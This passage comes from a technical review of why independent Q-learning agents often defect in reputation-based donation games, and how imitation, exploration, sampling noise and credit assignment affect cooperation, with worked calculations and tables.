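Defecting brings 1 more in both rows, but cooperating puts the learner in the top row next time. A learner that sees its own label can learn this in two stages. First, its estimates for encounters with a good label rise 5 above those with a bad one. Then the "max" term in the Q-learning update carries that difference back to the action that earned the label, making cooperation worth 0.99 × 5 − 1, or 3.95, more than defection. Value spreads from cell to cell in the same way in the corridor example, where each cell led recognisably to the next.

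Now remove the learner's own label, so that its table distinguishes only between good and bad partners. The next state is then the label of the next partner, which the learner's action doesn't affect. The "max" term is the same on average after cooperating and after defecting, so it drops out of the comparison. The current reward still contains help from the partner, but the learner earned that help with its previous action. As long as the learner keeps to one rule, it departs from the rule only through exploration, which has nothing to do with its label. It therefore receives the same average help whether it cooperates or defects, and the gap it sees is simply

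$$Q(\text{cooperate})-Q(\text{defect})=-c$$

The benefit b cancels out, so the gap is −1 whether the benefit-to-cost ratio is 5, 10 or 1,000. Geng and colleagues find the same cancellation in a game without reputations, where the next observation is always identical to the current one. The learner is right in that game, because cooperation brings no later reward, but the learner is wrong among discriminators. A higher discount factor doesn't help because it adds the same amount to both estimates. The learner could recover the full gap by counting the rewards from two consecutive encounters before each update, since the second reward includes the help it receives because of its label.

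### What did the 2021 learners observe?

Anastassacos and colleagues write that "states correspond to opponents' reputations" in their learning algorithm. Taken literally, this leaves out the agent's own label and produces the gap of −c. But earlier in the paper, they write that agents use both reputations to decide how to act. They define sixteen action rules this way and use the same scheme to classify what the agents learned. A table that covers all sixteen rules needs eight entries per agent, compared with four for a table based only on the partner's label.

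The rules they name in their results are the discriminator, its mirror image, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, which are exactly the four that an agent can express without seeing its own label. This slightly favours the literal reading, because agents that saw both labels would often have ended up with other rules. They would have had little experience of some combinations of labels and set their responses to those partly by chance.

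The runs with fixed discriminators are evidence against this explanation. Learners adopted the discriminator's rule once a fifth of the population followed it permanently, but a learner that always sees a gap of −c should have kept defecting. The baseline results are also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the explanation, since cooperation rose between ratios of 5 and 10 although the gap of −c doesn't depend on b.

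A learner without its own label can still come to cooperate, because its rule changes over time. Suppose it keeps one rule for a whole episode, about 40 encounters per agent, and updates its value table afterwards. The table below shows the average rewards we calculated for it among fixed discriminators, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and an exploration rate of 0.1.

| What the learner usually does | Average reward when it cooperates | Average reward when it defects |
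|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| Defects | −0.75 | 0.25 |

Within each row, defecting looks better by 1. But the learner gets most of its experience with each action while it is usually choosing that action. It may therefore end up comparing 3.75 for cooperating with 0.25 for defecting, which makes cooperation look better by 3.5.

A learner that starts out cooperating can return to cooperation after a period of defecting. Its rare defections earn high rewards, so its estimate for defection slowly overtakes its estimate for cooperation. The learner then starts to defect, gets a bad label and finds that defection now earns almost nothing. Its estimate for defection falls quickly because it is using that action all the time, while its estimate for cooperation still reflects the earlier, better period, so it goes back to cooperating. A learner that begins by defecting keeps defecting,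 because its occasional attempts to cooperate earn −0.75.

This mechanism doesn't easily explain the seeded runs, though. With two fixed discriminators among ten agents, a good label brings an average of only 1.11 per encounter. A learner that usually cooperates then earns 0.95 × 1.11 − 1, or 0.06, when it cooperates, and one that usually defects earns 0.05 × 1.11, also 0.06, when it defects, so cooperation no longer has an advantage. A learner that saw its own label would earn 0.99 × 1.11 − 1, or 0.10, more by cooperating than by defecting, but 0.45 less if there were only one fixed discriminator. The sudden rise in cooperation at 20% therefore fits learners that knew their own labels better than learners that didn't. Some learners may also have happened to discriminate early in training, which would have made good labels more valuable to the rest.

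It is unclear from the published description which table the agents used. If they saw only their partners' labels, they couldn't detect the main benefit of cooperation with their learning rule, and their defection is weak evidence about independent learners in general. If they saw both labels, they could have detected the benefit whenever enough partners discriminated, so something else must explain their defection.

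### Crediting help to the last good deed

The agents in Smit and Santos's experiments didn't see their own labels either. With an ordinary update, a donor in the one-sided game would have learned only that helping gives a payoff of −c. Smit and Santos's crediting rule avoids this because the entry for a donation moves towards −c when the agent donates, and later towards b if a donor helps the agent or towards 0 if a donor refuses.

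An agent is as likely to be donor as recipient in its next interaction, so on average each entry receives one update for the cost and one for the benefit. If a share x of the population discriminates and the rest defects, the estimate for helping a good recipient therefore settles around (bx − c)/2. The estimate for refusing one settles around 0, because the refusal earns a bad label. The gap is

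$$\frac{bx-c}{2}$$

This is positive when x exceeds c/b, the critical mass found by comparing total earnings. The table shows the gap that three kinds of learner see when everyone else discriminates.

| Learner | Gap at b/c = 5 | Gap at b/c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning, own label in the table, discount factor 0.99 | 3.95 | 8.9 |
| One-step Q-learning, own label left out | −1 | −1 |
| Smit and Santos's crediting rule | 2 | 4.5 |

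The rule works well here because it credits the action that earned the agent's current label. The agents don't have to learn how long a reputation lasts, because that is in effect built into the rule. Under a norm where reputation also depends on earlier behaviour, the same rule would give too much credit to the latest action.

The crediting rule may also help explain why Smit and Santos's learners cooperated so much less under simple standing (9%) than under stern judging (65%). A discriminator has to learn both to help good recipients and to refuse bad ones. In a population of discriminators at a ratio of 10, the estimate for refusing a bad recipient settles around 5 under both norms. The estimate for helping one settles around −0.5 under stern judging, where the donor loses its good label, and around 4.5 under simple standing, where the donor keeps it. The estimated advantage of refusing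 is therefore 5.5 under stern judging but only 0.5 under simple standing.

Agents can easily miss a difference of 0.5. Each update pulls an estimate towards either a small cost or a benefit of 10, and we calculate that with a learning rate of 0.1, a single estimate typically strays from its average by more than 1. Agents under simple standing would therefore often come to prefer helping bad recipients, and if enough of them did, defectors would have little reason to change. Agents did learn to cooperate under simple standing in Smit and Santos's 2023 experiment, which used a learning rate of 0.01, so these fluctuations would have been less than a third as large. That result is consistent with this explanation, although those agents also started with optimistic estimates.

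The Q-table studies that found substantial cooperation or discrimination gave their agents some way to connect cooperation with its later repayment. Agents in the studies by Geng and colleagues and by Chiva Gil saw their own reputations, and those in Smit and Santos's study used the crediting rule. On the literal reading, the 2021 agents had neither. This pattern is the best argument for taking the missing label seriously, but it isn't conclusive because the studies differ in so many other ways.

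### One learner among fixed partners

When a whole population learns at once, an agent may defect because it fails to learn that cooperation earns more reward, or because cooperation doesn't earn more among the defectors around it. The second possibility concerns equilibrium selection, meaning which of several stable outcomes a population reaches. Lin and colleagues removed it by fixing the behaviour of every agent except one. The learner's best response then stays the same throughout training, and no other learner can lead it to defect. If it still fails to learn that response, the cause is its own exploration or credit assignment.

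In their game, the recipient of each donation rates the donor from 0 to 1, and these ratings make up the donor's reputation. A larger donation can improve the donor's rating, which can persuade a later partner to give more. The donor's rating can also affect how it treats others, whose reputations then change, so the effects spread through the population. Lin and colleagues call the task of tracing these effects back to one's own behaviour the influence attribution problem.

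Their method, the reciprocity gradient, doesn't wait for the effects to show up in the rewards. The learner watches how each partner donates and rates, and trains a small neural network to predict that partner's behaviour. It then links these networks into a model of an entire episode and calculates how a small change in its own behaviour would alter its total payoff. For a single later donation, the calculation multiplies three quantities:

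- how much the learner's donation changes its rating
- how much that rating changes a later partner's donation
- how much that donation is worth to the learner

In the simplest version, which follows a literal reading of the 2021 paper, a donor looks only at the recipient's reputation. The reciprocity gradient can still capture the later benefit because the model includes the learner's own reputation, even though the learner doesn't use it to decide.

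The result of 99% of the full-cooperation reference comes from a population of three, made up of the learner and two partners. One partner never donated, and the other gave more when its own reputation and the learner's were both high, so the learner had to keep both reputations high. Of the established methods, TD3 and LR2 ended up giving almost nothing in this test, whatever the recipient's reputation. Lin and colleagues describe this as a locally safe choice that avoids the cost of donating but forgoes later help.

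A learner that sees a gap of −c would behave the same way. Lin and colleagues gave the established methods the same observations as their own learner. If those observations left out the learner's reputation, methods such as DDPG and TD3, which also look one step ahead, would have had the missing-label problem described above. The researchers themselves attribute the failure to learning from sampled rewards, in which the distant effects of an action look like noise. In populations where a single constant response was best, every method found it.

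In further tests, the reciprocity gradient's performance varied with the setting. In the three-agent test, the same agents met repeatedly, so partners could also repay the learner directly. When each agent met every other only once in each role per episode, the learner's payoff fell from 99% to 79% of the reference. The learner still based its donations on reputation, but it began to give everyone the same rating. Against partners who used stern judging, it earned 93 to 95% of the reference in populations of 5 to 30.

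The delay itself had a small effect. In a simpler test, partners rated donors by the amount they gave, and the learner could expect at most 4.5 per interaction. It earned 4.36 when partners considered only its latest rating and 4.26 when they considered its whole history. A long memory dilutes the effect of each donation, so the return comes more slowly.

The method also needs varied experience before it can model its partners. To learn the right response to stern judging, the learner first played 100 episodes with random donations. Otherwise, it would mostly have observed how partners respond to its current habits. Its model still overestimated the payoff by about 1 per interaction, but it was accurate enough for the learner to find a good rule.

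A simple Q-table may still succeed among fixed partners, since the 2021 learners learned to discriminate once some of the population was fixed. Deep methods for continuous donations search a much larger space of possible behaviour than a Q-table does. The reciprocity gradient has so far worked only for a single learner. If all of that learner's partners were defectors, it would correctly find that donating doesn't benefit it.

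### Paying for reputation immediately

Ren and colleagues' method, LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward), scales each agent's payoff by its neighbours' ratings. This largely removes the delay between cooperating and being repaid, because neighbours rate an agent straight after it acts and the rating affects its reward for that same round. LR2 did very well in Ren and colleagues' tests but poorly in Lin and colleagues' comparison.

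For example, an agent with four cooperating neighbours at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4.3 earns 4 by cooperating with all of them and 5.2 by defecting. Suppose its reputation starts at the maximum of 1, half of its payoff depends on reputation, and four bad ratings cut its reputation to 0.5. The reward for defecting is then 2.6 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 3.9. This is already less than the 4 it gets for cooperating, so the agent doesn't have to foresee that anyone will refuse to help it later.

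Ren and colleagues tested LR2 agents in two versions each of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Snowdrift game (in which a player does best to cooperate if the other defects). The agents cooperated at least 98% of the time in all six. Agents that saw only past actions, without reputations, never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they cooperated 10% and 28% of the time in the two Stag Hunts and about half the time in the Snowdrift games.

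Lin and colleagues object that LR2 assumes what it sets out to demonstrate, because its reward formula already makes a high reputation valuable. They also report that, although the paper describes scaling payoffs, the published code by default adds four times the agent's reputation to its reward instead. In the example above, an agent would then get 8 for cooperating and 7.2 for defecting, so defection would again be penalized immediately. Under either formula, agents receive part of the return on cooperation at once, so LR2's high cooperation rates don't show whether agents could have traced a delayed return back to cooperating.

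In Ren and colleagues' version without the altered reward, agents received both their own reputations and their neighbours' as inputs, so they had the information that the 2021 learners may have lacked. Yet they cooperated at the higher ratio of 11 but never at 4.3. Even an agent that sees its own reputation can learn the value of a good one only if others already respond to it, and these agents were still learning how to rate one another and how to act on the ratings.

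## What does imitation supply that individual learning lacks?

At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, a model of ten imitators predicts 70 to 75% cooperation under stern judging, while ten Q-learners hardly cooperated. Anastassacos and colleagues conclude that there is "a gap between social and individual learning" and that evolutionary models tend to overestimate how much cooperation reputations produce.

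Their comparison can't show what causes the gap, because the imitators in the forecast differ from the learners in their errors and exploration as well as in how they learn. Chiva Gil's Q-learners reached cooperative outcomes under stern judging without copying anyone, so the gap isn't universal. A similar gap does appear in games without reputations. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) compares pairs of Q-learners with an evolutionary model's prediction of which outcome survives occasional random changes. The learners needed more favourable conditions to cooperate than the model implied.

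Imitation models give players several advantages at once:

| What imitation models usually provide | What the 2021 Q-learners had |
|---|---|
| Complete action rules to choose from | A separate estimate for each action in each situation |
| Mutants that follow a new rule in every encounter | Single random actions, which go against the agent's preference in 5% of encounters |
| Copying, which passes a successful rule to others | Only their own rewards |
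| Exact average payoffs | Running estimates from their own recent experience |
| Reputations that settle before anyone changes rule | Labels and estimates that change during the same run |

### Complete rules and copying

The imitators in the ten-player model choose among only four action rules, two of which can sustain cooperation under stern judging. Anastassacos and colleagues point out that evolutionary models define the rules in advance and let players try them at random, whereas a Q-learner has to build its rule from separate choices.

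This matters most when everyone defects. A mutant discriminator applies its whole rule from the start, so a good label becomes more valuable to the other players.

A habitual defector that explores doesn't have this effect, because its random help is equally likely to go to good and bad partners. It begins to reward good labels only when, by its own estimates, cooperating is better with good partners and refusing is still better with bad ones.

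Copying can then spread a new rule even while players who use it earn less than defectors. The next table gives our own calculation for a population of ten containing only discriminators and defectors, at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. It assumes stern judging without errors and uses the copying formula given earlier, with β = 1. Payoffs cover one turn as donor and one as recipient.

| Discriminators among ten players | Discriminator's lead over a defector | Chance that a defector copies a discriminator after comparing payoffs |
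|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.73 | 32% |
| 2 | −0.43 | 39% |
| 3 | −0.09 | 48% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 68% |

A lone discriminator earns clearly less than the defectors, but a defector who compares payoffs with it still copies it about a third of the time. Once there are at least four discriminators, they earn more than the defectors. A single discriminator takes over a population of defectors about 7% of the time, while a single defector takes over a population of discriminators less than once in 100,000 attempts. Imitators can therefore escape universal defection fairly easily, although in the full model they can return to it through other rules, such as unconditional cooperation.

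Q-learners at this ratio also need a group of about four discriminators, but they cannot copy the rule from one another. Copying and whole-rule mutation therefore seem the most likely of the advantages in the first table to explain why ten imitators do better than ten Q-learners.

A direct test would be to let Q-learners in the 2021 environment occasionally copy a more successful agent's Q-table. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) describes a related model in which reinforcement learners also learn from others. In that model, reputation promotes cooperation by changing how agents use social information, rather than by directly rewarding cooperative acts. This shows that individual and social learning can work together, but it doesn't measure how much copying would reduce the 2021 shortfall in cooperation.

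### Exact payoffs

Imitation models usually let players compare expected payoffs, averaged over every partner and every round. Real players would have to judge from a few recent experiences, as Q-learners do. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) tests how much the averaging matters by changing only the payoffs that imitators compare.

The 100 players played long repeated donation games in pairs, without reputations. A player's strategy consisted of three probabilities of cooperating: in the first round, after the partner had cooperated, and after the partner had defected. Players compared expected payoffs in one version of the model and only their payoffs from the last round in the other.

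| Payoffs compared | Cooperation at b/c = 3 | Cooperation at b/c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoffs | 52% | 98% |
| Last round only | 37% | 51% |

When players remembered only one payoff, cooperation stayed at about 50% once the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) reached 5. A lone defector among players who always cooperate after cooperation and forgive a defection with probability q illustrates why. The established players help one another, so each earns b − c in the last round. The defector earns b if its partner has just forgiven it and 0 otherwise.

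If players always copy the higher payoff, only the order of these amounts matters. The defector looks better whenever it earned b, which happens with probability q in a long game. Cooperation therefore resists the defector if

$$q<\tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever the benefit. When players compare expected payoffs, the condition is

$$q<1-\frac{c}{b}$$

so the amount of forgiveness that cooperators can afford rises from 0.67 at a ratio of 3 to 0.9 at a ratio of 10. Short memory also makes defection harder to displace. At the higher benefit, it took an average of 798 mutants to replace a population of defectors when players remembered one payoff, compared with 159 when they used expected payoffs.

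Most of this disadvantage disappeared when players remembered just two payoffs, either from two rounds with one partner or from one round with each of two partners. Cooperation then came close to the level reached with expected payoffs.

Q-learners remember far more than one payoff. With a learning rate of 0.01, as in the 2021 experiment, their estimates are about as steady as an average of 199 equally weighted experiences. At Smit and Santos's rate of 0.1, the number is 19. The 2021 learners also cooperated more as the benefit-to-cost ratio rose from 5 to 10, the range in which imitators who remembered one payoff stopped responding to the benefit. Short payoff memory is therefore unlikely to be why Q-learners defect, although Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe studied imitators in repeated games, not Q-learners with reputations.

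### Reputations that settle first

Evolutionary models of reputation also rely on timescale separation, the assumption that reputations reach their long-run levels before anyone changes strategy. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) proves that if the mix of strategies stays fixed, reputations converge to a unique equilibrium under each of five standard norms, whether judgements are public or private. This result justifies using long-run payoffs as long as strategies change slowly.

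Smit and Santos use this assumption in their stability analysis, but their learners revise their estimates after every interaction, as often as labels change. They suggest this "could be a reason" for some of the differences between the learners and the stability predictions. They didn't test the idea, and no later test appears to have been published.

How plausible this is depends on how quickly labels settle. In a population of discriminators under stern judging, we calculate that the share of good labels moves 95% of the way to its long-run level after about three turns as donor per player. Defectors take about half as long. Unconditional cooperators need about 30 turns with the 2021 settings, because their actions preserve the existing mix of labels except when they explore or an observer makes a mistake.

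The description of the 2021 agents' stored experiences suggests that they updated their tables between episodes. If so, their 40 or so encounters per episode gave labels enough time to settle under each set of rules, and the missing separation would explain little of the 2021 result.

It could matter more for Smit and Santos, whose learners have no such pause. Even there, labels usually adjust faster than estimates, but when two estimates are close, a single reward can reverse an agent's preference and so change its rule. Under simple standing, agents had close estimates when deciding how to treat bad recipients, so the suggestion is more convincing there than under stern judging.

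The theory of learning agents makes the same assumption. Geng and colleagues derive their conditions for stable discrimination by assuming a very small learning rate, so that reputations settle before the agents' estimates change. Their simulated agents learned faster, though in batches, and the predicted rules still appeared.

Varying the batch size, which is the number of experiences between updates, is one way to test the idea. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) uses batch size to connect two extremes: players who adapt after every round, and players who keep their behaviour fixed over infinitely many rounds and so learn without random variation. It argues that small batches probably describe people in experiments better than the infinite limit does.

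However, increasing the batch size would give labels longer to settle, but the agents' estimates would also contain less sampling noise, which can help a population escape defection. A cleaner test would vary the number of interactions between updates while keeping the number of experiences agents learn from at each update the same. Higher cooperation with longer intervals would support Smit and Santos's suggestion.

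### Learning to choose among whole strategies

Geng and colleagues also gave learners complete strategies to choose from. Their agents played repeated donation games at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. Each strategy specified the probabilities of cooperating after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected. Of the 100 strategies, 96 were random and the other four were close to unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, copying the partner's last move and doing the opposite.

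An agent held a probability of using each strategy and adjusted these probabilities according to

$$\frac{dX_m}{dt}=k\,X_m\,(r_m-\bar r)$$

Here, Xₘ is the probability of using strategy m, rₘ is that strategy's expected payoff against the current population, r̄ is the average payoff over all strategies, and k sets the speed of learning. A strategy becomes more likely if it earns more than average. This equation has the same form as the replicator equation, the standard description of how strategies spread in an evolving population.

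The agents began with all strategies equally likely. Unconditional defection became the most common at first because it could exploit the many indiscriminate cooperators. Strategies that copied the partner's last move then replaced it, and later a more generous version took over, which cooperated after about a quarter of defections. Finally, the population cycled among generous copying, unconditional cooperation and doing the opposite of the partner's last move. Cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout this cycle.

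The result shows that learners can do very well with whole strategies, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having them. The agents also had exact expected payoffs, and they didn't have to discover any strategies because all of them were in use from the start. In effect, the experiment gave individual learners nearly everything that an evolutionary model gives imitators.

Cooperation in these games also did not require whole strategies. In another of the paper's simulations, ordinary Q-learners at the same benefit-to-cost ratio chose single actions after seeing both players' previous moves. They started from unconditional defection and learned to cooperate after rounds in which both players made the same choice, and to defect otherwise. This rule sustains cooperation and restores it after a mistake.

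The two kinds of learning favour different rules, though. Copying the partner's last move is never an equilibrium for learners who choose single actions, because an agent whose partner copies it does better to always cooperate if it values the future enough, and to always defect if it doesn't. Agents choosing among whole strategies temporarily adopted the copying rule as they moved away from defection.

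### When imitators must also evolve a norm

Imitation doesn't guarantee cooperation even when players have every advantage listed in the first table. In *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024), each player's strategy combined an action rule with a norm for judging others. Imitators copied both, so norms competed as well as action rules. Players kept private opinions, which could differ because of errors or different norms.

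The researchers studied a set of 36 distinct strategies that ignore the donor's own reputation and a larger set of 2,080 that can also take it into account. They used a supercomputer to run about 550 million simulations. Each simulation had a million donation games, enough for reputations to settle before the researchers compared payoffs.

| Population | Cooperation with the 36 strategies | Cooperation with the 2,080 strategies |
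|---|---|---|
| One well-mixed population of 50 | Almost none | Below 20% |
| Many groups of 50 | Mostly below 50% | Almost full over a wide range of benefits and error rates |

In well-mixed populations, these cooperation levels are far below what evolutionary stability allows. Simple standing produces high cooperation when everyone uses it, and earlier work had shown that it can be evolutionarily stable even with private opinions. But it rarely evolved, because a few players using it could rarely displace defectors. Under simple standing, a defector with a bad reputation regains a good one by refusing to help another player with a bad reputation, so players who follow the norm keep helping some of the defectors.

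L1, another of the leading eight norms, did better at displacing defectors. It judges most actions as simple standing does, but a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient stays bad, so defectors receive almost no help. Stern judging could not maintain cooperation in these simulations because private disagreements spread too easily.

The number of available strategies also mattered. When L1 competed only with unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, it was common and highly cooperative. With all 2,080 strategies present, L1 and similar norms could still replace defectors, but unconditional cooperators then spread by chance because they earned almost as much. Defectors then returned to exploit them. Complete rules therefore help most when the modeller has chosen a short, favourable list of strategies, as in the ten-player model.

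These imitators had a harder task than the 2021 learners, who saw public labels under a fixed norm. The forecast of 70 to 75% also assumed a fixed norm, so the imitators' low cooperation doesn't undermine it. But their results show that social learners can also fall far short of the stability prediction, so a large shortfall alone doesn't show that individual learning is the cause.

Dividing the population into groups removed most of the shortfall in cooperation for the larger set of strategies. Players met only members of their own group and usually imitated them, but they occasionally copied someone from another group, so successful norms could spread from cooperative groups to others. Murase and Hilbe found that a few groups of defectors survived and kept unconditional cooperators from taking over the other groups. Dividing the population worked only when there were enough groups for different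 strategies to coexist.

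## What do exploration, noise and simultaneous learning do?

When ten Q-learners start together under stern judging, they first learn from partners who still choose more or less at random and so don't reward a good label. Later, chance variation in experience can push learners out of defection. Slow learning about rarely used actions can also produce cooperation unrelated to reputation.

### Why early experience favours defection

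Suppose every partner cooperates half the time, whatever label it sees. Defecting then earns 1 more than cooperating at any benefit-to-cost ratio, and a good label has no value because partners don't respond to it. An agent would still learn to defect even if its table included its own label and it weighted future rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones.

Agents can learn this quickly. In the 2021 experiment, each agent had about 40 encounters per episode. While choices were random, that meant about 10 encounters for each combination of partner's label and action. With one update per experience, an estimate would take about 7 of the 10,000 episodes to move halfway to a fixed target.

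Anastassacos and colleagues say their agents defect for two related reasons: learners don't allow for changes in other agents' strategies, and behaviour is volatile at first, so early observations represent those strategies poorly. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) states the first point precisely for two players. At any moment, a learner faces a fixed environment made up of the game and its opponent's current strategy. Its estimates can therefore be accurate for current strategies but predict poorly what would happen if others began to discriminate.

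The 2021 experiments didn't test this explanation separately. Seeding made the environment steadier, but it also rewarded agents for good labels, so its success doesn't show which change mattered. Lin and colleagues' deep learners failed even among fixed partners.

A direct test would have agents take turns learning while the others keep their rules fixed. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares this alternating method with simultaneous learning for pairs of players, but no published experiment appears to have tried it with reputations. We expect that agents starting with random rules would still end up defecting. The first learner would face nine partners with random rules and learn to defect. The second would face eight such partners and one defector, and would also learn to defect, and so on through the group. The lack of an initial convention would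 therefore be enough to prevent cooperation, even if no agent's partners changed their rules while it was learning.

Simultaneous learning also makes agents' estimates lag behind their partners' behaviour. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, studied two Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma without reputations or memory of past moves. At one exploration setting, the learners no longer settled into stable behaviour once the discount factor exceeded about 0.75. When one agent cooperated more, the other's estimated value of defection rose faster than its estimated value of cooperation, because it was defecting more often. It then defected almost all the time, which lowered the first agent's payoffs, and eventually the two swapped roles. This lag can prevent learners from settling on any rule, but the 2021 learners mostly settled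 on defection.

### How sampling noise helps learners leave defection

An agent that learns from a few encounters may by chance see cooperation do unusually well. If it then cooperates more, and others do the same, the population can reach a state where cooperation really is better. Averaging over many encounters makes such chance results rarer. Geng and colleagues show that the random part of an update shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch halves the noise.

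They tested this in a Stag Hunt with learners that began by defecting. The learners switched to cooperation faster with smaller batches and stayed stuck in defection with larger ones. In another game, played in groups on a network, agents with fewer connections collected fewer experiences between updates and reached cooperation sooner.

For the Stag Hunt, Geng and colleagues derive how often the learners switch between the two equilibria. Let R be the payoff when both players cooperate, S the payoff for cooperating alone, T the payoff for defecting alone and P the payoff when both defect. With batch size B and learning rate α, the transition rates are

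$$\lambda_{C\to D}\asymp \exp\!\left[-\frac{B(R-T)^2}{\alpha(T-P)^2}\right],\qquad \lambda_{D\to C}\asymp \exp\!\left[-\frac{B(S-P)^2}{\alpha(R-S)^2}\right]$$

The symbol ≍ means that each formula gives only the dominant exponential factor of the rate. The numerators contain the disadvantage that chance must overcome to make the other action look better. The denominators contain the range of possible payoffs from that action, since a wider range produces more noise.

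In the simulated game, R, S, T and P are 4, 0, 2 and 1. A defector has to overcome a disadvantage of 1 before it prefers cooperation, but its trials of cooperation bring either 0 or 4. A cooperator has to overcome a disadvantage of 2, and its trials of defection bring only 1 or 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formulas become exp(−0.625B) for leaving defection and exp(−40B) for leaving cooperation:

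| Batch size | Factor for leaving defection | Factor for leaving cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | e⁻¹⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵ | e⁻⁶⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷⁸ |
| 64 | e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | e⁻²⁵⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹¹² |

Increasing the batch size from 16 to 64 makes escape from defection about 10¹³ times rarer. At both sizes, learners are far more likely to leave defection than to leave cooperation, so over a long enough run they would cooperate nearly all the time.

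The formulas rest on several assumptions:

- The learner plays against a copy of its own current policy.
- Exploration is rare.
- The batch size times the exploration rate is much larger than 1, so that almost every batch contains both actions.
- Noise is weak enough that switches are rare.

The simulation used an exploration rate of 0.1, so learners try the less preferred action on average only 0.8 times in a batch of 16 and 3.2 times in a batch of 64. The third assumption therefore fails for the smaller batch and holds only loosely for the larger one. A version of the formulas that allows for more exploration gives exponents of about −7.6 and −30 for leaving defection, so batch size still has a very large effect.

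The self-play assumption matters most when cooperation depends on reputation. In self-play, a learner that switches to cooperation is rewarded at once because its copy switches too. In a population of ten under stern judging, one agent that starts to discriminate gains almost nothing until two or three others do the same. The formulas explain why noise helps, but they would greatly overstate how easily such a population escapes defection.

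### The earlier finding in repeated games

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, had already found that noise has a large effect when the same two learners play repeatedly. Their agents remembered both players' last moves, and the only equilibrium that robustly supported cooperation was to cooperate if those moves matched and defect if they differed.

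Barfuss and Meylahn first removed the noise by calculating average updates, as if each batch were infinitely large. At most 40 to 50% of random starting tables then led to the cooperative rule, and only if the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1. With finite batches of 2,048 or 4,096 experiences, more than 80% of runs reached it. The result held for many batch sizes between 1,000 and 10,000. They suggest that noise is less likely to move learners away from the cooperative rule than from other rules, so runs accumulate there.

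Agents took about a million rounds to reach high cooperation when they updated after every round, and about 100,000 when they updated in batches. But the batch runs also used a higher learning rate (0.3 rather than 0.1) and a higher exploration rate (0.1 rather than 0.01), so batching may be only part of the reason they were faster.

### Were the 2021 runs too short, or the updates too smooth?

In the 2021 runs of 50,000 episodes, five times the baseline length, each agent had about two million encounters. That is more than Barfuss and Meylahn's learners needed, but the populations without seeds still mostly defected. If escaping defection depends on a rare coincidence, the wait can grow exponentially as noise weakens, so making a run five times longer helps little.

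In Geng and colleagues' formulas, smoothness depends on the batch size divided by the learning rate. The table compares this ratio across experiments. The 2021 learners have two entries because it is unclear from the published description whether they made one update per stored experience or averaged each episode's experiences.

| Experiment | Batch size | Learning rate | Batch size divided by learning rate |
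|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues, one update per experience | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Anastassacos and colleagues, averaging each episode | About 40 | 0.01 | About 4,000 |
| Geng and colleagues, with reputations | 64 | 0.1 | 640 |
| Barfuss and Meylahn | 2,048 and 4,096 | 0.3 | About 6,800 and 13,700 |

Barfuss and Meylahn's updates were smoother by this measure than the 2021 updates, and their learners still escaped, although each needed only one partner to change with it. The amount of noise a population needs depends on both the game and the learning settings.

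Our own, more specific estimate starts with a settled population of defectors under the 2021 settings. We assume that the agent updates once per experience and that its table of values depends only on the partner's label. For a partner labelled good, the true difference in value between defecting and cooperating is 1. The agent's estimate of this difference fluctuates, partly because it rarely updates its value for cooperation.

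| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Typical fluctuation, learning rate 0.01 | Typical fluctuation, learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.5 |

At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and the learning rate of 0.01 that Anastassacos and colleagues used, cooperation looks better to an agent only after a fluctuation of about four standard deviations. An agent would almost never make this mistake, and about four agents must make it at the same time to form a self-supporting group. At a ratio of 10, two standard deviations are enough and the group needs only three agents. Individual agents would sometimes try cooperating with good partners, but three doing so at once would still be uncommon.

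So the updates were probably too smooth for escape at a ratio of 5. The calculation also suggests that a larger benefit helps in another way, because it doubles the noise in the rewards while the cost of cooperating stays at 1. Repeating the 2021 experiment with a learning rate of 0.1 would test this. Chiva Gil's finding that random variation in updates helped populations under stern judging is consistent with this explanation.

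### Too little and too much exploration

Exploration gives defectors a chance to discover cooperation, but it also disrupts cooperation once it exists. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes both effects in two Q-learners without memory of past moves. High exploration or fast updating let them leave defection, but joint cooperation was brief and alternated with disorganised periods in which usually only one player or neither cooperated. These periods lasted long enough to lower the players' estimates, and both players fell back into a long period of defection.

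*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two learners that remember the last round can, with high probability, move from constant defection to a rule of cooperating when their last moves matched, if the learning and exploration rates are small enough. More exploration makes it harder for that rule to remain an equilibrium, though at an exploration rate of 0.01 the outcome was almost the same as with none.

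Reputation can complicate this pattern. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the baseline exploration rate of 40,000 Q-learners on a grid and found that cooperation was most vulnerable at intermediate rates. Cooperation increased when agents with worse reputations than their neighbours explored more and those with better reputations explored less. Exploring gives an agent a chance to repair a bad reputation but puts a good one at risk.

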